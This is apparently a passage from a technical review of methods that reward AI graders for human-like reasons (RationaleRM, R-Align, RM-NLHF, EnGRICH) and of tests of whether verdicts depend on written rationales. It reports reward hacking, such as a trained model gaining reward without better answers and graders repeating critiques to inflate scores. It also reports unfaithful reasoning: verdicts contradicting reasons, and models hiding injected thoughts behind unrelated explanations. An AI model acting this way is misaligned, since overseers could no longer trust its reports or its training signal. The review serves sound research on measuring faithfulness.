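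The trained model saw only the graders' verdicts, not their reasons, so the 7-point gain must have come from differences between the two graders' verdicts. But the experiment had no third copy of the model trained with an untrained grader, so the outcome reward may again have done harm that the reference reward avoided. Li and colleagues found no such gain when they trained a smaller model with their Gemma grader. The model scored 19.2% on the creative prompts when the grader was trained with the outcome reward and 18.9% when it was trained with the reference reward.

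### Better judgment or better prediction of annotators

A grader could earn more of this reward by getting better at finding defects or by learning which defects these particular annotators tend to mention. The training prompt calls for the second skill, since it instructs the grader to predict which answer "human expert annotators" will favour.

The annotators' habits are quite regular, partly because of their instructions. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report that the justifications in HelpSteer3 averaged 215 characters, so an annotator who noticed six problems would have had to leave most of them out. The guidelines for code also stressed established style and readability, and comments on code mentioned complexity more often than comments in other areas. In the older *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 90.1% of the justifications cited factors close to the attributes the annotators' guidelines emphasised.

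One of the RationaleRM examples shows how such habits could help a grader. A user asked for a list of fighting moves for a video-game character. The annotators criticised the weaker answer for calling the setting "streets of anger" instead of "Streets of Rage", for its inconsistent formatting and for leaving out a section. Before training, the grader named the missing section, but its other reasons included misspellings and wording. After training with the reference reward, it named all three defects and still listed two misspellings. It may have read the answers more carefully, or it may have learned that annotators complain more about a wrong name or an untidy list than about small differences in wording.

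The creative writing test was meant to separate these possibilities, because a different group of annotators had written its references. Training with the reference reward raised rationale consistency only from the untrained grader's 0.239 to 0.253, a difference that could easily be noise with just 207 test pairs. A gain this small would be expected if the grader had mostly learned the habits of the HelpSteer3 annotators.

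But the creative-writing test differs from the training data in its task and the form of its references, as well as in its annotators. Annotators had to describe at least two strengths and two weaknesses of each answer, and the lists include praise, such as that an article has a complete and logical structure. A grader that has learned to list only defects will miss those points, even if it reads the answers well. The small gain is therefore consistent with learned habits but doesn't establish them. A cleaner test would give the HelpSteer3 pairs to new annotators under the same instructions and compare the grader's reasons with theirs.

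The grader's judgment may have improved even though the gain over the untrained grader was small. Consistency on creative writing was 0.253 with the reference reward and 0.168 with the outcome reward, and the other model also benefited most on creative writing. Together with the JudgeBench results, this makes it unlikely that the grader learned only to imitate the annotators' comments. Most plausibly, it kept or improved its ability to find defects and also learned which ones HelpSteer3 annotators would mention.

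Even a real improvement at finding defects would not show that a grader's verdict depends on the reasons it writes. If the grader settles its verdict before writing, training it to name defects could improve internal features that the verdict also relies on. The verdicts would then become more accurate even though the written list had no influence on them.

### Verdicts that contradict the grader's reasons

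The most direct evidence comes from an ablation in which Wang and colleagues removed the reward for correct verdicts and rewarded a grader only for its reasons. The grader began to give verdicts that were inconsistent with those reasons. Evidently, a grader can learn to write the reasons annotators give without basing its verdict on them.

Wang and colleagues added figures for this in the version they published at the ACL conference in July; the February version had none. They also added results for a reward that sums the two parts, with a weight of λ on the reasons and 1 − λ on the verdict. The figures below appear to be for the larger grader, since two rows repeat its scores.

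| Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Verdict contradicts reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% | Not reported |
| Reasons only | Not reported | Not reported | 7.8% |
| Sum, with λ = 0.8 | 87.8% | 83.1% | 16.5% |
| Product | 87.1% | 82.0% | 0.9% |

The sum produced more than twice as many contradictions as rewarding reasons alone, even though it gives some weight to the verdict. This is because it rewards reasons separately, which leaves a grader free to override a mistaken list (see the discussion of the swap effect). With an average precision of 0.42, the reward is 0.53 for a right verdict and 0.33 for a wrong one, so a grader gains 0.2 by ignoring a list that favours the wrong answer. When only reasons are rewarded, the verdict can drift, but a grader gains nothing by contradicting its list.

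The grader trained on the sum was also slightly more accurate than the one trained on the product, although its verdict contradicted its reasons in about one case in six. The difference on JudgeBench is only about four pairs out of 350, so the ranking could easily change. But a grader evidently doesn't need to follow its written reasons consistently to score well, which weakens any argument that the accuracy gains show verdicts depend on those reasons.

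When the two rewards are multiplied, the grader can't earn either one alone, so training no longer pushes it to go against its list of reasons when none of them match the annotators'. When the reasons do match, they usually support the labelled answer, and the grader is rewarded for choosing that answer. This is probably why contradictions fell to 0.9%.

The product still leaves some incentive to contradict the list, because references can include defects in the better answer. Suppose a grader comparing the Tips advertisements lists only one matching reason, and puts it first, which is that the winning answer leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Its average precision is 1/4, so it earns 0.25 if it chooses the answer it criticised and nothing if it chooses the other one.

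Reasons that rarely contradict a grader's verdicts can also be wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for graders, used an automatic classifier to infer a verdict from each rationale. When a grader's verdict disagreed with the human label, 65.8% of the rationales still implied the grader's own verdict, and human checks suggested the true share was higher. This consistency could arise because the verdict depends on the reasons or because the grader generated reasons to fit the verdict.

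The product reward does not distinguish between the two. The settings for RationaleRM's graders also allow free-form thinking, which the reward does not score. A grader could choose the longer answer during that thinking and still list the defects that annotators would mention, like the length grader in the worked example. Whenever the label also favoured the longer answer, the grader's verdict would not contradict its list.

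## Rewarding graders for agreeing with a whole reference explanation

RationaleRM gives a grader credit for each human reason it names. Three other methods from 2026 compare the grader's rationale with a whole explanation, or with a checklist made from one: RM-NLHF (January), R-Align (February) and EnGRICH (October). They differ mainly in who wrote the references and in how they reward a right verdict given with the wrong reasons.

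| | R-Align | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of references | Gemini 3 Pro, usually with the label in view | Human comments; elsewhere a model predicts the score | Checklists, first learned from human comments |
| Agreement score | Match or no match | F1 of core arguments, with a cut-off at 0.5 | F1 over the checklist |
| Reward: right verdict, full agreement | 1 | 1 + λ | 1 + λ |
| Reward: right verdict, no agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
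| Reward: wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here λ is the weight on agreement, which was 0.5 in EnGRICH.

### R-Align and spurious correctness

Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write the reference explanations for R-Align. HelpSteer3 pairs come with human comments, so they told Gemini to merge these into one explanation and treat the annotators' findings as fact. Most of the training pairs came with only a label, which Gemini used to explain why the preferred answer was better.

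During training, another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, identifies the decisive factors in the reference explanation, such as a calculation error, and checks whether the grader's rationale explicitly names them. A vague remark that one answer is more detailed does not count, nor does a complaint about tone when the decisive factor is a maths error. The result, *m*, is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

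With *v* for the verdict and *l* for the label, the rate of spurious correctness among correct verdicts is

S-Corr = Σ 1[*v* = *l* and *m* = 0] / Σ 1[*v* = *l*]

The F-Score, which is the fidelity score mentioned earlier and is unrelated to F1, covers all *N* test pairs:

F-Score = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*v* = *l* and *m* = 1]

The sums run over the test pairs, and 1[…] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The F-Score therefore equals accuracy × (1 − S-Corr). The training reward applies the F-Score's condition to a single judgment.

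Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with this reward and, for comparison, with an outcome reward. These are the results for the 14B grader on HelpSteer3:

| Training | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | F-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Outcome reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Reference reward | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

The reasons changed far more than the accuracy of the verdicts. Between the two trained graders, spurious correctness differed by 17.7 points and accuracy by 0.8. On PPE-Preference, another benchmark, both graders were 65.7% accurate, but spurious correctness was 45.7% with the outcome reward and 26.9% with the reference reward. RewardBench 2 was the only benchmark where accuracy clearly improved as well, from 88.1% to 92.0%. The outcome reward didn't always make the reasons worse. For the 8B grader on HelpSteer3, it lowered spurious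 correctness slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

### Gemini 3 Pro as author, judge and contestant

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test references, judged whether each rationale matched them, and was one of the 20 graders tested. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, at 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%.

On PPE-Preference, Gemini agreed with only 62.7% of the labels, fewer than most of the other graders. Yet when it did agree, its reasons matched the reference 98.4% of the time. Gemini may be very good at finding the decisive reason, but a model that explains the same choice twice and then compares the two explanations would get a similar score.

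For the other 37% of those pairs, Gemini had written a reference defending an answer that it rejected when it graded without the label. Its instructions were to explain why the labelled answer was superior, not to decide the winner. If it found no material difference, it was to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justified the label. Some references may therefore cite the surface features that R-Align is meant to discourage.

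Other reference explanations may give a respectable reason for a choice that a person made on superficial grounds. Suppose someone preferred the longer answer because it looked thorough, and Gemini writes that it covers more of the question. A grader that decides by length and writes "covers more of the question" then gets the full reward. Training would teach the grader to imitate a justification written after the fact.

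A human check supports Gemini's judgments of whether rationales match the references. Annotators compared 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales with the HelpSteer3 references, and Gemini's judgments agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.90. (F1 combines precision and recall. If 60% of the rationales matched, a judge that accepted everything would score about 0.75.) But the annotators did not judge whether the references were right. The sample also came from the only dataset whose references are based on human comments, so the check doesn't cover the explanations that Gemini wrote from a label alone.

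### Reasons written with the answer in view

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied how seeing the answer affects the reasoning a model writes. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, chatbot questions with finished answers and had it write reasoning that led from each question to its answer. They then measured the answer's influence on the reasoning in three ways.

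Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning. Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the reasoning makes the answer to predict. Trajectory anchoring is how much surer the model becomes of each next word when it can see the answer:

(1/*T*) Σ [H(next word | question, text so far) − H(next word | question, answer, text so far)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the sum runs over the *T* words (strictly, tokens) of the reasoning.

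Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced lexical anchoring, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the study's scale, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it, although they did not test this explanation by examining the network's internals. R-Align's prompt for HelpSteer3 similarly tells Gemini to write as if it had analysed the answers itself and never to mention the experts. The required verdict can still shape a reference that reads like an independent analysis.

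The same study fine-tuned other models on reasoning written by a larger model that could see the answer. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Much of this drop may be due to the training questions, which contained little mathematics of that kind. When the larger model drafted an abstract outline before writing the reasoning from it, the score after training was 40.0%. So the way the reasoning was written seems to matter, but the difference is two of the competition's 30 problems.

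R-Align should be less exposed to this problem. The models in that study learned to reproduce the text, whereas R-Align's grader never sees the reference. It writes its own rationale without the label and earns a reward if that rationale matches the reference. The grader will seldom write a reason that occurs only to someone who already knows the winner, so training will seldom reinforce such reasons. It will mostly reinforce reasons the grader can guess, including general merits such as thoroughness.

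Lai and colleagues respond to a different objection, that a pair may have several valid reasons and strict matching penalises all but one. They accept this in principle but argue that it matters little in practice, because strong models tend to give the same reasons as the references. On HelpSteer3, only 11.7% of correct verdicts from GPT-5 with thinking and 12.4% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro were spurious by their measure. GPT-5 comes from a different company than Gemini, so its agreement with the references can't be explained just by Gemini favouring its own style.

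The convergence is less complete than those two models suggest. DeepSeek-V3.2's figure was 24.9% without thinking and 29.5% with it. The comparison also checks whether a rationale covers the decisive factors, so a model that lists many points has a better chance of including them. The figures also depend heavily on what the rationales are compared with. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which introduced RM-NLHF, compared critiques on HelpSteer3 with the human comments and found that 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, about twice R-Align's figure. Even complete convergence would show only that the rationales agree with the references, not that the verdicts depend on the rationales.

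### Similar accuracy, opposite effects

The case for looking beyond accuracy began with a comparison of Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, an open grader trained with an outcome reward. Their accuracies were 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, and within a point of each other on the other two benchmarks. But 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 were spurious, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's.

Lai and colleagues used each grader to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The grader compared the copy's answer to a prompt with another model's answer, and the copy earned +1 if the grader preferred its answer and −1 if not. Reward rose steadily under both graders. The copy graded by Qwen3-14B improved on outside benchmarks, but the one graded by RRM-32B got much worse, so it had learned to earn reward without giving better answers. Length alone probably doesn't explain this, because an answer too much longer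 than the comparison answer automatically earned −1.

The team then repeated the training with its own graders. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks beforehand, and these are its averages afterwards:

| Training of the grader | 8B grader | 14B grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Outcome reward | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Reference reward | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The RationaleRM experiments lacked a comparison with untrained graders. Here, graders trained with the reference reward beat untrained ones by 1.6 and 2.6 points, so the reference reward did more than prevent damage from the outcome reward.

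Across the graders, these averages correlated strongly with the F-Score on HelpSteer3 (*r* = 0.947) and weakly with accuracy (*r* = 0.366). The pattern was similar on the other two benchmarks. Lai and colleagues conclude that the F-Score predicts how useful a grader will be for training better than accuracy does.

But the correlation rests on only seven graders, the six in the table and RRM-32B. With so few, a standard 95% interval for the accuracy correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. The graders are also not independent, since six of them are two Qwen3 models and their trained versions.

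One grader, RRM-32B, also accounts for most of the contrast. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.90 for the F-Score and 0.81 for accuracy. RRM-32B differs from the other graders in its base model, size and training, any of which could have caused the collapse. Even without RRM-32B, the F-Score has the higher correlation on all three benchmarks, so it may well carry extra information, but seven graders are too few to tell how much. These correlations also don't establish that better reasons caused the better results.

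### Core arguments and a learned substitute for references

RM-NLHF takes its references directly from people. About 36,000 of its 164,000 training pairs come from HelpSteer3 and have human critiques. Wang and colleagues, who developed RationaleRM, say that RM-NLHF relies on the similarity of critiques, whereas their own method matches individual reasons. The two methods differ less than this suggests, because RM-NLHF also counts matching arguments.

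A language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the core arguments from both critiques, meaning those strong enough to justify the verdict on their own. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, only that error counts. Precision P is the share of the grader's core arguments that match a human one, and recall R is the share of the human arguments that the grader recovers. The similarity is their harmonic mean:

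F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus of λ if F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the human critique names one fatal error. A grader that names that error and one other core argument has an F1 of 0.67 and gets the bonus. If it names two other arguments, its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus. A grader therefore gains by being selective, whereas RationaleRM hardly penalises extra reasons at the end of a list.

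The team had a good practical reason to use references, because GPT-5 mini judged critiques much more accurately with them. On 49 critiques that the team had labelled by hand, it was right 49% of the time when it judged a critique directly and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's core arguments with those in the human critique.

For the other 128,000 or so pairs, which have no human critique, a second model called MetaRM predicts the reward from the prompt, both answers and the grader's critique. It learns from the HelpSteer3 pairs, where the program can calculate the correct reward, and it keeps learning during training because the grader's critiques change. A version that stopped learning at the start became steadily less accurate.

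MetaRM lets a limited set of human critiques supervise more training pairs. But as with other scalar reward models, nobody can tell from its score whether it checked the critique against the answers or recognised language typical of good critiques. So for more than three-quarters of the training pairs, the grader is rewarded for critiques that a model predicts a human would agree with.

The team also found that the grader's agreement reward could rise while its accuracy fell. When they rewarded recall alone, the grader wrote more and more criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. When they used F1, the grader repeated the same criticism many times late in long training runs, and its reward for agreement rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The team then told the comparing model to give repetitive critiques a score of 0.

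RM-NLHF improved accuracy, but by less than the paper states. The paper lists the 7B grader's average over seven benchmarks as 64.8%, but the seven listed scores average 63.4%. The same training without the agreement bonus gave 61.6%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The effect on a model trained with the grader was larger. With four language models as judges, the model trained with the RM-NLHF grader won 52.3% of direct comparisons, the one trained with the outcome-reward grader won 39.4%, and the rest were ties.

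An appendix makes the stronger claim that supervising the critique achieves "causal alignment", on the grounds that RM-NLHF trains both the critique and the verdict that follows it. But a grader can learn to produce both without basing the verdict on the critique. The supporting evidence only compares the graders' vocabulary, which doesn't show whether their verdicts depend on their critiques. The RM-NLHF grader used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the outcome-reward grader, and it wrote "incorrect" more often and "comprehensive" less often.

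### EnGRICH's checklists

EnGRICH uses human critiques to learn what a good critique should mention. Li and colleagues had human comments for 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. They used a large model, Qwen3.7-Max, to turn the comments into short checklists of specific claims about the two answers. They then trained a checklist writer to produce such lists from the prompt and answers alone. Unlike Gemini in R-Align, the checklist writer does not see the label when it writes.

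A separate model marks each point on the checklist as correctly covered, missing or misstated in the grader's critique. With *c*, *u* and *e* for the number of points in each group, the score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *u* + 2*e*)

If a critique covers two points, misses one and misstates one, it scores 4/7, or 0.57. Leaving out the misstated point would raise the score to 0.67, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. A correct verdict earns 1 plus half this score.

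EnGRICH also addresses the problem in the worked example that a grader learns nothing from a pair it always gets wrong. If all eight judgments of a pair are wrong, the program shows the grader one of its critiques with the marked checklist, but not the label, and asks for a new judgment. If the new verdict is right, the grader trains on the new judgment as though it had produced it without help. Li and colleagues caution that a successful revision does not by itself show that the critique's evidence improved.

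They also retrained RM-NLHF on their own data, which allows a direct comparison. The figures are average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91% | 63.10% |
| Outcome reward | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| EnGRICH | 69.22% | 70.32% |

RM-NLHF performed almost the same as the outcome reward, and did so again when the Gemma graders were used to train another model. On creative writing, that model scored 19.2% with the outcome-reward grader, 19.7% with the RM-NLHF grader and 21.4% with the EnGRICH grader. A competing team retrained RM-NLHF for this comparison, using different base models and a third as many human critiques as the original. Still, the large advantage in the original experiment does not seem to carry over easily to other settings.

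EnGRICH's own gains are clearer, but they do not come from human reasons alone. The checklist writer keeps learning while the grader trains. On pairs without human comments, it gets a higher reward if its checklist scores critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. When Li and colleagues stopped this continued training, the Gemma grader's average fell to 66.7%, below the outcome-reward grader's.

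Accuracy rose as the team supplied more human critiques, so the critiques did help. But on most pairs, the checklist gradually fills with whatever points tend to accompany a correct verdict. If graders that choose by length usually also say that the longer answer is more complete, completeness will look like a useful point to check.

### What a better-trained model reveals about the grader

In all three projects, as with RationaleRM, the model trained with the grader learned only from the grader's verdicts. Where rewarding the grader for agreeing with a reference explanation improved that model, the reward must have changed the grader's verdicts as well as its reasons. This rules out the simplest form of mimicry, in which only the reasons change.

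The references may have improved the verdicts by teaching graders to favor the answers that language models favor. Gemini wrote R-Align's references, and language models score several of the benchmarks. With the 14B graders, three general-ability benchmarks scored by language models accounted for about two-thirds of the reference reward's advantage over the outcome reward. With the 8B grader, the trained model's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

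Some gains appear where a program checks the answers, so shared taste can't explain all of them. When RM-NLHF's grader picked the best of eight solutions to each coding problem, 86.0% of its choices passed the tests, compared with 75.0% for the outcome-reward grader and 77.1% without selection. EnGRICH's grader raised a model's score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, from 84.8% to 87.1%, while the outcome-reward grader lowered it to 83.7%.

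The references may also have helped simply by giving the grader more feedback, since they distinguish judgments that an outcome reward scores the same. Training a grader on references shuffled among the pairs could test whether the references' content matters. That grader would get a similar amount of feedback but no useful information about the answers it is judging.

If the content does matter, the grader has probably become better at noticing real defects, and its verdicts may well depend more on those defects. That would be progress towards reason dependence, but it would not establish text dependence, because a model trained on the grader's verdicts would turn out the same whether the grader reached those verdicts before or after writing its reasons.

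Even when a grader's verdicts improve, its rationale can omit factors that affect them. Sun and colleagues argue that agreement with a reference doesn't establish that a rationale supports its verdict. They tested the 8B R-Align grader on HelpSteer3 pairs in both orders. It chose the same answer both times in 72.2% of pairs, compared with 67.9% for the untrained model. Swapping the answers therefore changed the verdict in more than a quarter of pairs, and a reference reward doesn't encourage a grader to mention this effect in its rationale.

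## Tests that edit, cut or replace the written reasons

To test text dependence, an experimenter has to control what the grader writes. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. So anyone who runs the model directly can type the start of its output and let it continue as if it had written that text.

In the example of the failed presentation, suppose a grader writes: "A acknowledges the user's feelings. B is clinical and lectures the user. So A is better." The experimenter saves this rationale and the verdict, alters the rationale, and inserts it into a new output for the same prompt and answers. The grader then either gives its verdict immediately, which isolates the effect of the inserted text, or writes more first, which gives it a chance to correct that text.

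The simplest measure is how often the verdict changes. *LIFT* (2025), a method for training problem solvers to rely more on their written steps, uses a finer measure, which for a grader would be

log p(*v* | *x*, *r*) − log p(*v* | *x*, *r*′)

Here *v* is the original verdict, *r* is the original rationale and *r*′ is the altered one. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of verdict A from 0.99 to 0.60. The grader still picks A, but the measure is log(0.99/0.60) = 0.50, so the text had some influence.

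Either measure needs a comparison with unedited runs, because things other than the edit can change a verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, ran one grader with the same prompts on two providers' servers, with settings meant to remove randomness. The verdicts differed in 62 of 279 cases.

### Cuts, errors, paraphrases, filler and swaps

Many later studies build on the tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The model tested was a large Anthropic assistant, not a grader. It solved multiple-choice problems, usually with three to six sentences of reasoning.

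For the truncation test, they cut the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. Averaged over the cutting points, the answer differed from the original 44% of the time on algebra problems but only 2% of the time on easy science questions. For the error test, they had another model put a mistake into one sentence and let the assistant continue from there. One problem required 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6% and then chose 4.67% from the options. Inserted errors changed the answer more often than cuts did, but both tests ranked the datasets in almost the same order.

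To test whether the exact wording matters, Lanham and colleagues had a model that had not seen the question paraphrase the reasoning. The assistant's accuracy hardly changed, so the wording probably didn't encode hidden information. They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the assistant benefited just from having more tokens to compute with. The dots did not improve accuracy.

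A swap replaces the whole rationale with one that favours the other answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used a version of this test on models that choose actions, combining the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another in 396 cases. For a grader, the new rationale must be about the same pair of answers, because one from an unrelated pair would describe answers the grader cannot see.

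The table applies the five tests to the presentation example.

| Test | Inserted text | If the verdict changes | If the verdict stays A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | "A acknowledges the user's feelings." | The missing text mattered, or the cut disrupted the grader | One sentence was enough, or the grader had already decided |
| Error | "A ignores the user's feelings." | The verdict responds to the claim | The grader ignored the claim or corrected it |
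| Paraphrase | "A shows that it understands how the user feels." | The wording matters apart from its meaning | The meaning matters, or nothing in the text does |
| Filler | A row of dots | The content mattered, or the dots disrupted the grader | The grader did not need the content |
| Swap | "B explains why the user froze and how to prevent it. A mostly offers comfort." | The verdict follows the text | The verdict does not follow the text |

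A good grader should reject the inserted error after rechecking answer A. Following the error would show that the grader's verdict depends on the written reasons, but it would also make the grader worse. The swapped rationale is a fairer test because everything in it is roughly true of the two answers. It changes which considerations the text emphasises without requiring the grader to accept a visibly false claim.

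Comparing a grader's accuracy with and without a rationale is a poor substitute for these tests. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy on a set of logic questions by only one point, yet cutting it changed more answers than on any other dataset except algebra. The reasoning changed many answers, but it made them wrong about as often as it made them right.

Most of the evidence on graders nevertheless comes from comparisons of this kind. *OSReward* (2026) tested graders that watch screenshots and decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Thinking before the verdict raised the weakest grader's accuracy by 2.8 points and the strongest one's by 0.4. Strong graders may be able to judge most of these cases without writing anything, in which case the text would add little. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), graders generally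 became less consistent when the prompt told them to give a verdict without an explanation. Writing a rationale therefore does affect some graders' verdicts, but neither comparison shows whether those verdicts depend on the reasons in it.

### Verdicts copied from the rationale

These tests can mislead mainly because a rationale usually includes its conclusion. A grader can copy "So A is better" into its verdict and ignore every reason before it. If an experimenter replaces the whole rationale, including that sentence, with one that favors B, the verdict flips and the grader appears to rely on its reasons.

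Xu found that the text a grader has written can settle its verdict before the grader gives it. The graders in this study checked factual claims against evidence and had to write their reasoning before giving one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or insufficient evidence. For one grader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Xu recorded the probability of the verdict's first token. Across 279 responses, the median was 1.000 and the lowest value was 0.99998. In 57 of these responses, the grader chose "supported" or "refuted" although the dataset labelled the evidence as conflicting, and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of them.

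Xu concludes that the prose already contained the verdict and the final token only copied it. The figures alone don't show whether the grader weighed the evidence while writing or settled on a verdict at once and wrote prose to match. They do show that the final token is a poor measure of the grader's uncertainty. An edit that removes one reason but leaves the conclusion in place may not change a probability this close to 1, even if that reason led the grader to its conclusion.

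A rationale can also state its conclusion at the start. In the example from Lai and colleagues, both the rationale about bullet points and the one about empathy open by calling A the better choice, and both end with "A > B". If an experimenter cuts such a text anywhere after its first few words, the remaining text still names A as the better choice, and the grader can copy that. The order also affects how to interpret the rationale. Reasons that come after the opening choice cannot have produced it, so they can affect the verdict only if they lead the grader to reverse that choice.

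To separate copying from weighing reasons, the experimenter has to vary the reasons and the conclusion independently. Three imaginary graders, all of which normally prefer A, would respond like this:

| Inserted text | Grader that copies the conclusion | Grader that weighs the written reasons | Grader that judges the answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for B, "B is better" | B | B | A |
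| Reasons for B, "A is better" | A | B | A |
| Reasons for A, "B is better" | B | A | A |
| Reasons for B, no conclusion | Depends on what else it uses | B | A |

The ordinary swap in the top row cannot distinguish a grader that copies the conclusion from one that weighs the reasons. Changing the reasons while keeping the conclusion can, but the text then contradicts itself, and a grader might treat the contradiction as a mistake. Removing the conclusion avoids this problem, but the experimenter must also remove scores, opening announcements of the verdict and phrases such as "the stronger answer". The grader should then give its verdict immediately, or it may write a new conclusion and copy that.

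A grader that thinks at length before writing a rationale can also state its conclusion in the thinking text. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 reasoning models. A keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts, compared with about 28.6% of the visible answers. These models were solving problems, not grading, but the result shows how much the two texts can differ. If an experimenter edits only a grader's visible rationale, the original reasons and conclusion may remain in the thinking above it.

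Models don't always copy their final answers from the conclusions of their written reasoning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a user repeatedly pressed Qwen3-32B to abandon its answer. When the model first gave in, its thinking still ended at the correct answer 50% to 55% of the time on three sets of questions. Some of the graders trained for RationaleRM also gave verdicts that contradicted their own lists of defects. Experimenters therefore have to test whether each grader copies its verdict from its written reasons.

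### Reasons without a conclusion

One of Xu's experiments comes close to testing graders with reasons alone. Each grader first listed the evidence for and against a claim, without giving a verdict. In a fresh run, it received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and chose a verdict. The table gives the share of claims with conflicting evidence on which the grader still took a side.

| Grader | Without the list | With the list |
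|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% |

The improvement for the first three graders is larger than chance would easily explain, so written reasons can change a grader's verdict even when they don't state one. But the graders also took sides despite contrary evidence in their own lists. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side, its list contained evidence for the other side. The same was true in 23 of 33 cases for Claude Sonnet 5.

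GPT-5.6 Terra may also have responded more to the list's form than to its content. On claims whose evidence all pointed one way, it wrongly answered "conflicting" 20% of the time with the list and 9% without it. A list divided into evidence for and against could make any claim look disputed. A list with the same layout but different items would test this. The list was also part of the prompt rather than the grader's own output, and the grader still wrote new reasoning before its verdict.

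### Injected thoughts

The largest experiment on inserted text used problem solvers. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 requests for which one item, such as Einstein, nearly always appeared. They then inserted a sentence into the model's thinking with an instruction to leave that item out, and let the model continue. Half of the inserted sentences gave an absurd reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The others gave a plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

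The team generated 45,000 lists, 15,000 of them without any insertion. These are the shares that still included the expected item:

| Model | No insertion | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

Text in the thinking clearly has a large effect on these models' answers. But every inserted sentence also stated the decision to avoid Einstein, so the experiment has the same problem as a swap that includes the conclusion. For the two Qwen models, an absurd reason worked about as well as a plausible one, which suggests that they mostly followed the decision rather than the reason. DeepSeek-R1 followed the absurd version more often, perhaps because its wording was more emphatic. A sentence that criticised Einstein without telling the model to omit him would better test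 whether reasons matter.

The models seldom mentioned the inserted thought when Hao and colleagues asked why they had left the item out. When the thought gave an absurd reason, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 5.1% of the time, Qwen3-235B 17.9% and Qwen3-8B 1.0%. The models usually offered an unrelated explanation, such as wanting scientists from a wider range of fields. Asking a grader afterwards what influenced its verdict therefore can't replace editing its written reasons.

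The position of the inserted text also mattered. When the team put a similar sentence in the user's prompt, the model wrote that the user wanted the item left out. The model presented the decision as its own only when the sentence was in its thinking. So a rationale may affect a grader differently when an experimenter quotes it in the prompt than when it appears in the grader's output.

### When the answer settles

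Cutting the text at many points also shows when a model settles on its answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) interrupted a reasoning model at intervals on two sets of problems and asked for an answer each time. It counted the answer as fixed once all later answers matched the final one. The answer was fixed before the end in 88% of attempts on one set and 83% on the other, and in half of all attempts this happened within the first 36% of the thinking. The model often kept checking its answer for a long time without changing it.

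The model may still have needed the first third of its thinking to decide, with only the rest superfluous. An experimenter who edited the last few sentences would then find no effect and might wrongly conclude that none of the reasoning affected the decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, too, reasoning text substantially influenced the chosen action, but less once the model already strongly preferred that action. Tests on graders should therefore try edits at several points and record how likely each verdict was just before the edit.

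Very early confidence can be a sign of a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues cut off a solver's reasoning after each step, prompted it to begin an answer, and measured its confidence by how concentrated its probabilities were on a few continuations. They called a solution a shortcut if the solver got the answer right with a hint and wrong without it. A solver using a shortcut tended to be confident from the start, while confidence otherwise built up gradually.

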